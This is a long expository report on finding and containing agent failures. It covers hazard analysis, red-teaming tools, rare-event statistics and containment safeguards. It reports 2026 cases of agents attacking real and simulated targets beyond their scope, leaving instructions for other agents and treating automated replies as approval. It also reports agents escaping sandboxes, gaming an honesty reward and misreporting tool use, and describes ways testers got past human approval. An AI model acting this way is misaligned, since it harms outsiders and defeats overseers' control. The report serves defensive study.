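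Microsoft then spent a year attacking deployed agents to find their weaknesses. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories of failure. These include plugins whose descriptions contain hostile instructions, agents that claim more authority than they have, and information planted early in a session to distort later decisions. The testers were most consistently successful at getting past human approval, sometimes through a series of steps that each seemed too minor to review. Microsoft advises operators to split combined actions into their parts and to write approval requests from the tool calls themselves, not from the agent's description.

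The new categories mainly concern attackers. They would not help much in predicting the false police tip or the attempt to kill every process, which nobody had prompted. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 public AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the share may have changed, but an operator who used only the attacker categories would probably miss many ordinary mistakes. The categories work better as a check on a finished STPA table. For each one, the operator asks whether it could occur in this system and which control would detect or prevent it.

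### Tabletop exercises and pre-mortems

A written analysis can establish that a person has the authority to stop an agent, but not whether that person would know what to do in an emergency. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency in their real roles, can help test this. Brennen describes a 60-minute exercise from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US government agencies. In its fictional scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in an AI tool for detecting faked videos, just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants have to decide what to do before anyone understands the fault.

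Brennen says that finding the cause can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before release that covers what to do with the system in the meantime. She also lists nine topics for a response policy, including who decides during an incident, how to reproduce the fault, how to preserve the evidence, and when to watch the system instead of stopping it. The slides give no results from the exercises, so they do not show whether participants later responded better.

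For the storage agent, the exercise could begin with an alert about unusual deletions while the user is on leave and the oldest deleted files are six hours from being purged. It would test whether the engineer on call can pause the agent and suspend the purge. If only the user can do so, the control structure is missing a command. Such practice seems worthwhile because, in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff had seen a warning and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

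In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the agent has already caused a disaster, and each member writes down how it happened. They write before anyone speaks so that junior staff are less likely to defer to the manager. Their answers can include losses and controllers that the analysts forgot. For example, someone in finance may be the only person who knows that a seemingly abandoned folder supplies data for the annual accounts. A pre-mortem is therefore most useful before the analysts draw up the STPA table, while a tabletop exercise is most useful afterwards.

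### Whether these methods find unseen failures

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They also say that in some cases where an accident had happened without the analysts knowing about it, only STPA identified the cause. This would be strong evidence, but it comes from the method's advocates, who refer readers to presentations at their workshops.

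Sulaman and colleagues reached a different result when they compared the methods on a car's collision avoidance system. STPA produced 22 hazards, 11 of which had no match in the FMEA. FMEA, the older method, produced 21, 8 of which had no match in STPA. (A summary diagram in the paper counts 9 hazards unique to STPA, not 11, because two STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA.) STPA gave more detailed causes, but they conclude that the two methods deliver similar results.

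The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If one method finds a hazards, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / m.

Counting each match once, a is 22, b is 19 and m is 11, so N is 38. The two methods together found 30 different hazards, so about eight were missed by both. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But both methods probably catch the obvious hazards, so the true number missed is likely higher.

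Evidence from software companies is encouraging but weaker. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google has since adopted STPA to anticipate hazards, according to an article by its engineers for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. But the claim about the four incidents was made in hindsight, when it is much easier to see where a failure belongs in a diagram. The false police tip, for example, is easy to place under "given when harmful" now, but analysts would have found it beforehand only if they had considered that the people who receive forms could suffer a loss.

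Microsoft's taxonomy comes closer to a fair test because the company published its predictions before testing them. A year later, it reported that testing had confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. Its announcement does not give the number in each group.

An operator can test the analysis better by saving a dated copy before release and comparing it with the near misses of the following year. If the analysis listed 14 of 20 near misses, it covered 70% of them, although with so few cases the true share could be from about 46% to 88%. The result will be too high if the operator built its monitors from the same analysis, because those monitors look for the failures it lists.

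### Correcting the analysis

These methods depend on an accurate diagram of the system. Before July 2026, an analyst at Anthropic would have left the open internet connection out of a diagram of the cybersecurity tests, and the resulting table would have had no entry for attacking a real organisation. So the operator has to check the diagram against the running system and confirm that connections meant to be absent are absent. Agents can also add connections themselves, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did with their message board.

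The methods also depend on the parts staying much the same. An aircraft's brakes may respond to the same commands for decades, but an agent can get a new model, prompt or tool in a week. A new model immediately makes the frequency scores in an FMEA unreliable. STPA is less affected because its entries describe what would happen if a command were given, not how often that is likely to happen.

The method's weak point is its reliance on a list of commands, which is short for an agent with three storage tools but endless for one that can write and run its own programs. When the list is endless, analysts should instead list effects, such as deleting data, sending it outside, spending money or changing permissions, and ask the four questions about each.

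Near misses show where the analysis is wrong, so the operator should look for each one in the table. If the table has an entry and a rule for it, the safeguard failed or never worked as described. If it has an entry but no rule, somebody judged the danger too unlikely or too minor to need one, and similar judgements need another look. If there is no entry, the analysis left out a controller, a command, a kind of feedback or a set of circumstances.

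Suppose the storage agent, told to save money, sets a whole folder to expire after one day, and a colleague notices in time. The table has no row for this, because the analysts assumed the agent would delete data only with the delete command. The operator should add a row for changing expiry dates, fill in its four cells, and look for other settings that can destroy data. Anyone running a similar agent should check for the same gap.

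## Searching for failures in simulation and red-team tests

According to the hazard analysis, the storage agent might shorten the recovery period and so destroy files it had already deleted. To find out whether a particular agent would do this, the operator has to put it in that situation, somewhere it can do no damage, and see what it does. This deliberate search for failures is called red-teaming. The red team, which may be people or models, tries to make a system misbehave or to defeat its safeguards.

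Testers have four main ways of producing such situations. They can vary a near miss that has already happened, have a model invent scenarios, imitate tools that would be dangerous to use for real, or rerun past work with a new model.

### Varying a known near miss

The stuck processes are a good place to start. The tester keeps the jammed machine and varies four conditions: whether the agent has a tool that stops only its own searches, whether its permissions cover a colleague's job, whether the user has set a deadline, and whether the jam comes early in the session or after several hours. Two settings for each condition make 16 combinations, and running each combination 20 times makes 320 runs. Every run helps measure the effect of all four conditions, because each condition splits the runs evenly, with 160 having a deadline and 160 having none, for example. Comparing two groups of 160 gives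 an 80% chance of detecting a condition that raises the rate of sweeping kills from 10% to about 21%.

The usual way to analyse such results is to model the odds of the dangerous action:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

Here p is the probability of the action, and each x is 1 if its condition is present and 0 if not. A condition with coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b. Suppose the agent kills everything in 5% of runs when none of the conditions is present, a deadline multiplies the odds by 3, and a long session multiplies them by 4. The deadline alone raises the rate to 14% and the long session alone to 17%, but together they raise it to 39%. A tester who tried them one at a time and added up the increases would expect 26%. (The model assumes that the odds multiply in this way, which the tester should check against the runs that had both conditions.)

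In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used models of this family to measure how 12 features of the environment, six strategic and six non-strategic, affect unsanctioned behaviour. The distinction can help a rule writer choose a remedy. If an agent breaks a limit mostly when it stands to gain, the operator should change the incentive or enforce the limit. If non-strategic features matter just as much, clearer instructions may achieve more.

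In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges the common criticism that red-teamers find worrying behaviour by deliberately searching for it, so a striking example does not show how common the behaviour is.

Searching can also exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose a tester tries 50 variants, runs each 20 times, and the agent's true failure rate is 5% in all of them. There is a 55% chance that at least one variant fails four or more times, an observed rate of at least 20%. A tester who reports that variant's rate has used the same runs to choose the case and to measure it. Järviniemi and colleagues took explicit steps against this mistake, which they call circular analysis. The simplest precaution is to run the chosen variant again and report only the new runs.

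### Auditing models and judges

Varying a known failure only finds similar failures. To search more widely, Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025. A person writes a short, plain instruction, such as "see whether an agent told to save money destroys recoverable copies". A model called the auditor writes a system prompt, invents a user and a set of tools, and simulates both over many turns. It can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A second model, the judge, scores each transcript for different kinds of misbehaviour, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores.

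For the release, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions against 14 models. Besides deception and other expected faults, it found that models sometimes tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as a company putting clean water into the ocean. A person writing tests for dangerous actions would probably not have thought to check for this. The models seemed to respond more to whether a story resembled a scandal than to whether anyone would be hurt.

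Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios meant to elicit it, runs them and scores the results. The first published results covered four behaviours and 16 models. A tester can use Petri to find an unexpected failure, then Bloom to measure how often it recurs in fresh scenarios. Using fresh scenarios also avoids circular analysis.

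Both tools depend on the judge. Anthropic compared Bloom's judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That judge largely agreed with humans about which transcripts were worse, but its scores could still be too high or too low. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them perfectly, but it would flag too many as failures.

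A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of clean runs, and it flags a share k of all runs, the true failure rate is

r = (k − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a hand-checked sample shows that the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of clean runs. If it flags 6% of one model's runs and 5% of another's, the corrected failure rates are 2.3% and 1.2%. The first model therefore fails about twice as often, even though the flagged rates are close. The correction depends on how accurately the sample measures the judge's errors, and when failures are this rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can completely change the result.

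Researchers can also improve the models that judge test runs. For a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, AISI had a model read each run's reasoning and actions and label both the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised this judge several times to reduce false positives. The labels on individual actions let a reviewer check a verdict by going straight to the action that led to it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although it had not prompted any model to cheat.

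An auditor's scenarios can be unrealistic, and an agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would in use. In the second version of Petri, from January 2026, Anthropic added a check on whether the auditor's messages would be plausible in real use. AISI built a tool on top of Petri to simulate realistic deployments, and used it to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

The auditor's limited range of scenarios is harder to fix. A thousand scenarios may be variations on the few dozen plots it tends to produce, so a clean result is weak evidence about other situations. It helps to take the starting instructions from rows of the hazard table, answers from a pre-mortem, or complaints from users. A tester can also use auditors from different developers and see whether they find the same failures.

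### Simulated tools and services

A test can reveal an agent's dangerous habits only if the agent has something it could damage. Building a realistic bank, inbox or cloud service for every test is slow, so in 2023 Ruan, Dong and colleagues had a model imitate the tools instead. Their system, ToolEmu, gives the model a description of a tool and the agent's call, and the model writes a plausible result, so no real money or files are at risk. A harsher version sets up situations where a careless agent would do damage, and another model then grades what the agent did.

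"Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox" tested agents on 144 cases with 36 sets of simulated tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases. The researchers had chosen cases in which a mistake would be serious, so this figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures the system identified could happen with real tools, so nearly a third were products of the simulation or the grading. The models are long out of date, but anyone who builds a simulator should still have people check whether the failures it finds could happen with real tools.

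Tools imitated by a model can become inconsistent in long sessions. An agent may delete a file at step 10 and still be able to read it at step 200, because the model has lost track of the deletion. The agent then either learns that its actions have no consequences or realises that the setting is false. A machine that has stopped responding is also difficult to imitate, since the model tends to return some output where the real machine would return none. For tests that depend on what earlier actions changed, it is safer to keep the files and accounts in an ordinary program and use the model only for what a program handles poorly, such as emails from colleagues.

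Developers now test agents in more realistic settings. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. The company looked for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls, and reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take such actions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these categories describe effects, the results are easier to apply to a new tool than a list of forbidden commands would be.

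### Rerunning past work with a new model

Real traffic contains situations that no scenario writer would invent. One example is the habit mentioned earlier, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. In December 2025, OpenAI described this habit in GPT-5.1 and traced it to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Probably no one would have written a test for it in advance, but a judge can find it by reading a model's answers to enough ordinary requests.

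OpenAI applied a related method to Astra before release. The model's system card, which covers its capabilities and risks, reports a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

A rerun of that size would turn up about five instances of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, but it would have a 58% chance of missing one that occurs once in 100,000. The kind of tasks matters as much as the number. OpenAI's staff are skilled programmers, and their requests may be clearer than those of customers who have never used a coding agent. Past requests also reflect what people trusted the older model to do. If users give the new model longer jobs and wider access, it will encounter situations absent from the old traffic.

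Of the four methods, reruns are the only one with published figures on how well they predict behaviour in use. OpenAI's forecasts for conversations, described earlier, were typically off by a factor of 1.5. An auditor's invented scenarios have no such link to real use, so their failure rate cannot be read as a forecast. It makes sense to use these scenarios to discover what an agent might do, and reruns to estimate how often it will do it.

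### AISI's runs on the live internet

In the July tests described at the start, AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. The tests accidentally became an experiment in agent behaviour when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

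Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

These are not failure rates for ordinary products, for the reasons given earlier and because few users ask an agent to break into a network. They are hard to interpret even for this test, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Statistics that assume independent runs therefore don't apply, and AISI might get two bad runs or thirty if it repeated the test.

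In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its limits. But agents also went outside the limits in runs where they had everything they needed, so that belief explains only part of the behaviour. According to OpenAI's account of the same tests, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it included no rules for using the internet. AISI had given the agents internet access for one purpose but never stated it.

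A rule writer can fix that with one sentence, such as "use the internet only to download published software". Better still, the operator can limit the connection to the sites that supply this software, so the rule does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

AISI also says that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A permission based on a judgement about what the model can or will do should therefore lapse when the model changes, unless the operator decides to renew it.

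The outcome depended heavily on people outside the test. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Under the double grading suggested earlier, the incident would be graded low for its actual result and high for its worst possible result, since nothing in the institute's own controls would have prevented the worst result.

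### AISI's simulation of the same danger

In September AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, this time with simulated developers and software projects and no connection to live systems. The cyber classifiers were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that harms users through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

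If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and three for GPT-5.6 Sol. If there were 48 independent runs per model, Astra's true rate in this test could be from about 17% to 44%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as 6%. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

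To turn the 29.2% into a failure rate for a product, one would need two further numbers:

P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(agent completes the attack, given the situation) × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

The test measures only the middle term, which is how often the agent attacks once the situation arises. Nobody has published real figures for the other two terms, so the ones in this example are invented. If a comparable situation arose in one session in 10,000 and the safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks, the agent would do harm in about one session in 700,000. AISI also warns that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them, so the attack rate in a real setting could be higher or lower.

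The percentages also count only completed attacks, so they mix willingness with ability. A weaker model might try just as often and fail. According to AISI, Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the two older models, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A developer who wants to know whether training has helped should count attempts separately, as in the dispute over patching.

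AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This direct test of the obvious fix to the July prompt shows that the fix is worth making but is not enough on its own.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra was right to ask, but the test environment should not have replied that way. Many unattended agents run with a similar automatic reply so that they don't stall on a question. Operators should ensure that this reply can never authorise an action that needs approval. If no person answers, the harness should refuse the request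 and let the agent continue with something else.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent results, although the system card includes them. Both sets of results may be accurate, because a model could respect a clearly marked target and still look for a forbidden route when the permitted ones fail. An operator who chose a model on either score alone could be misled, and should check what situation each test put the model in before comparing percentages.

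The September test also shows the value of information from the July incident. AISI concludes that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing new models. It adds that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

### Isolation before a test begins

Red-team tests try to provoke an agent's worst behavior, so testers have to assume that it will occur. National Law Review reports that the three US agencies' voluntary practices tell operators to design controls in the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that agents should have only the access that the task needs, on machines that the operator uses once and discards. The practices also say that network traffic should go through a monitored gateway to a short list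 of approved addresses, and that operators should use AI systems as red-teamers only where an action outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems.

The recommended practices also include canaries, which are files or accounts that no legitimate task requires. An agent that accesses one has gone outside its limits, and the alarm does not depend on a judge interpreting the agent's motives.

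Such controls make tests somewhat less realistic. An agent in July needed the internet for tools, and a tester who cuts the connection may underestimate what the agent can do. Testers can copy the tools into the test environment beforehand. They can also simulate services that the agent must be able to attack or deceive, as AISI did in September. AISI is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and will now require a positive reason for internet access. OpenAI has announced more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access after the attack on Hugging Face.

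A later AISI test shows why several layers of protection are better than one. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more initial internal access than AISI had intended. The error made the results harder to interpret, but it put no outsider at risk because internet access was off this time.

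An isolated test environment can still reveal information to the agent inside it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. An agent that can learn this much can tell that it is being tested, and it knows of a real person it might try to contact. Testers should remove staff names, internal addresses and old logs from the machine. They can then have a separate agent, under the same isolation, look for anything they missed.

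Most of the errors that turned tests into incidents or spoiled their results in 2026 would have been cheap to catch.

| Check before the first run | Error that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Try to reach outside networks from the test machine | Anthropic's evaluations were online although their prompts described a closed simulation |
| Compare the agent's starting access with the written design | The Zero Energy models began further inside the network than planned |
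| Solve the task by the intended route | Some of AISI's July prompts led agents to believe that no such route existed |
| Plant a violation and confirm that the live monitor stops the run | General security monitoring, not a monitor on the test, alerted AISI in July, three days after the behaviour began |
| Delete accounts, messages and files from earlier runs | Agents in July reused what another agent had left behind |
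| Ask for a forbidden permission and read the reply | An automated answer in September allowed Astra to treat its own judgement as approval |

Someone who did not design the test should carry out these checks and have the authority to prevent the run from starting. Under the US practices, senior leadership makes the final decision and should be satisfied with the level of risk before any run starts or resumes. The practices also call for a shutdown policy that covers failed monitors as well as misbehaving agents. If the monitor stops receiving traces, the run should stop, because nobody can then tell whether the agent's actions are still confined to the test.

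## Limiting harm from failures nobody foresaw

Some failures will surprise an operator however well it searches for them. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within the limits. Those tests should catch a repeat, but to prepare for other unforeseen failures, an operator needs a rough idea of how much it has missed and safeguards that limit the damage whatever goes wrong.

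### How much remains unseen

Part of the answer is in the operator's own log. Suppose it holds 200 near misses, and 12 of them are the only example of their type. Take any near miss out of the log and look for its type among the other 199. The search fails for those 12, so 12 of the 200 would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next near miss stands in almost the same relation to the existing 200, so

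P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N = 12 / 200 = 6%,

where n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of near misses. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The operator should expect about three new types among the next 50 near misses. The estimate is rough: if six other types had appeared exactly twice, the 95% range would run from about 1% to 11%.

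The calculation assumes that the next near miss comes from the same source as the last 200. A new model or tool breaks that assumption, so the operator should start a new count after each change. If the new model's first 20 near misses include eight one-offs, the estimate is 40%, even if the old log gave a lower one.

The estimate also depends on how the events are sorted. It is 100% if the 200 near misses are described in so much detail that each is unique, and zero if they are sorted only into "deleted something" and "sent something". A sensible convention is to put two near misses in the same type if one rule would have stopped both, and to keep that convention from year to year. Hundreds of agents that join one attack should count as one event.

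Even a good estimate of how often new types of failure will appear does not measure how much harm they will do. It also leaves out any type the operator cannot detect.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of predicting whether a behaviour that someone has already named, but that did not appear in a modest test, will appear when the model handles a thousand times as many requests.

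The same request can produce different answers, so each request has some probability p of producing the behaviour, even if one try shows nothing. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it often follows a power law,

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

which becomes a straight line on suitable axes. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

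Suppose we rank the 1,000 requests in a test by p, the chance that a request causes a failure, and the top 1% starts at 0.01% and the top 0.1% at 0.1%. If Q is the p at which each top group starts, −log Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, as the group becomes ten times rarer. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 requests, where Q is about 2%. The worst of those 100,000 requests would then be expected to fail about once in fifty tries, compared with once in a thousand for the worst request in the test.

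Small probabilities also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions to predict how likely a model was to answer the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of thousands, though mostly where the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler curve, which matters because a low forecast makes a model look safer than it is.

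They also tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that a model would make the bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what an agent does after six hours of work.

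The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test, and the researchers checked them only up to a thousandfold increase. Measuring p also takes a lot of computation, so most of their experiments used the probability of one exact harmful sentence as a substitute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures the chance of any harmful answer with less computation by steering the model towards such answers and then correcting for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator whose results could be used in the same forecasts. Such methods are needed because, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns, the deployment simulations of Williams and colleagues lose resolution when events are rare enough.

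All of these methods require someone to think of a behaviour and define it first. Before July 2026, probably nobody at Anthropic was forecasting how often an agent would give false testimony about a murder.

### Safeguards that work without a description

Some safeguards limit what any action can cost, so they apply equally to failures on the list and failures missing from it.

| Safeguard | Harm that it bounds | Work that it costs |
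|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | What the agent can touch, and for how long | Requests for missing access, and renewals that interrupt long jobs |
| No network by default | Leaks and attacks on outsiders | Staff have to copy in software and keep it current |
| Reversible actions and backups | Lost or damaged data | Storage, and regular practice at restoring |
| Caps on spending and speed | Damage done before anyone notices | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
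| Separate approval for what cannot be undone | Permanent losses | The agent waits for a person with time to read |
| A stop that works from outside the agent | Everything after the decision to stop | Lost work and half-finished changes |

Together they allow an operator to calculate the largest loss. Take the storage agent again. Its credential expires after eight hours (T), and a person checks its work before renewing it. It may delete 200 files an hour (r) and spend $500 per credential (S). Every deleted file stays recoverable, and restoring one costs $5 of staff time (c). A missing file could bring down a customer's service at $1,000 an hour (d), and staff need up to four hours after the check to restore it (R). If everything the agent does is harmful and nobody notices until the check,

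largest loss = S + rTc + (T + R)d = $500 + $8,000 + $12,000 = $20,500.

A one-hour credential cuts the largest loss to $6,500, but someone must then check the agent 24 times a day instead of three. At 15 minutes a check, that takes six hours a day instead of 45 minutes. The longer credential is probably better for most companies.

This estimate assumes that the backups work. At $1,000 for each file that nobody can restore, 1,600 deletions would cost $1.6 million if the backups failed, so the operator should practise restoring files before trusting the estimate. The estimate also leaves out leaks, which backups cannot undo. If the agent can read 10,000 customers' records and has any way to send them out, the operator should assume that all 10,000 could leak.

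Caps should apply to the whole group of agents as well as to each agent. Fifty copies of the storage agent run on the same model, so they may all make the same mistake on the same night, for a loss of about $1 million.

#### What the developers changed

Large developers spent much of their effort in 2026 on credentials and networks. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that contain its models. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For this effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features until they had met set criteria.

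OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* uses the term "offline world" for the replacement. A closed network still needs testing. When OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet before engineers repaired the weaknesses.

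Developers can reverse some training failures if they save copies of a model along the way. In February, Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from a copy saved before this behavior appeared. Without that copy, it would have had to train the behavior out and could not have been sure it was gone.

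Anthropic's testers refused very few dangerous commands, so approval works only if requests are rare. For the storage agent, the actions that need approval might include emptying the recovery folder, shortening the recovery period and sending anything to a customer. The agent's own credential should not permit any of these actions. After a person approves one, a separate program can carry out exactly the action that person saw.

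The stop has to work even when the agent does not cooperate. OpenAI built a "Control Room" that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It operates in the systems that run the model, so it does not depend on each project having its own off switch. At its speed limit, the storage agent could make two more deletions in 35 seconds. OpenAI's targets allow much more time for deciding to stop, with up to an hour after monitoring picks up a problem to raise the alert and rule out a false alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work stops automatically, without waiting for a decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

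A program that a model has started can keep running after the model is stopped. A complete stop also revokes the agent's credentials and cancels its waiting jobs.

### Widening access in stages

The largest possible loss grows with the number of agents. If the company above can afford to lose $500,000, it should run no more than 24 storage agents until experience or tighter caps justify more. Staged access applies this idea throughout a model's development. Each stage exposes more people and systems to the model, and it advances only after meeting a condition.

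OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before each advance. In research, models work inside sandboxes because OpenAI cannot yet rely on their behaviour. In internal deployment, staff can give models access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI depends more on training and live monitoring. The same model can be at different stages for different uses. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security.

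How much damage is acceptable at a given stage depends partly on who suffers it. In thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference with outsiders if OpenAI could easily afford the total damage and paid for it, but he would not extend this to unbounded damage. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, would allow training only with a guarantee that it does not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Heelan's position is stronger where outsiders never agreed to take part, since later payment may not undo the harm of disrupting a hospital for a day. It is reasonable to set a damage budget only for the operator's own losses, and to require a closed network wherever the agent could hurt outsiders.

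#### Conditions for stopping and starting again

People who set conditions during a crisis are under pressure to resume. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to set them earlier. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes this form. A model with a "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

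These commitments specify the capability in advance, so they can miss a failure that nobody expected. An operator can add triggers that don't depend on predicting a particular misbehaviour. For example, all the storage agents might stop if one reaches a system outside its task, if the monitor loses contact, or if nobody can explain an event within a day. Each trigger needs a named person who can act on it and a written test for restarting. "When we are confident" is a poor test because it doesn't define what would count as failing. A better test is for the operator's strongest model to make 1,000 attempts to leave the sandbox without succeeding. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n bound would then put the success rate below about 0.3%.

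### The pauses of 2026

The two developers stopped some of their work at least four times that year.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Repair and recertification of each faulty environment |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and evidence from smaller runs |
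| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | New practices for evaluators and a live classifier in training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Attacks on its own containment, and repairs |

During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for broken tasks, wrong settings or rewards that a model could get by cheating. A month is a long time to go without changes, but a fault rate that high suggests the company could not have kept up by fixing environments as they came in.

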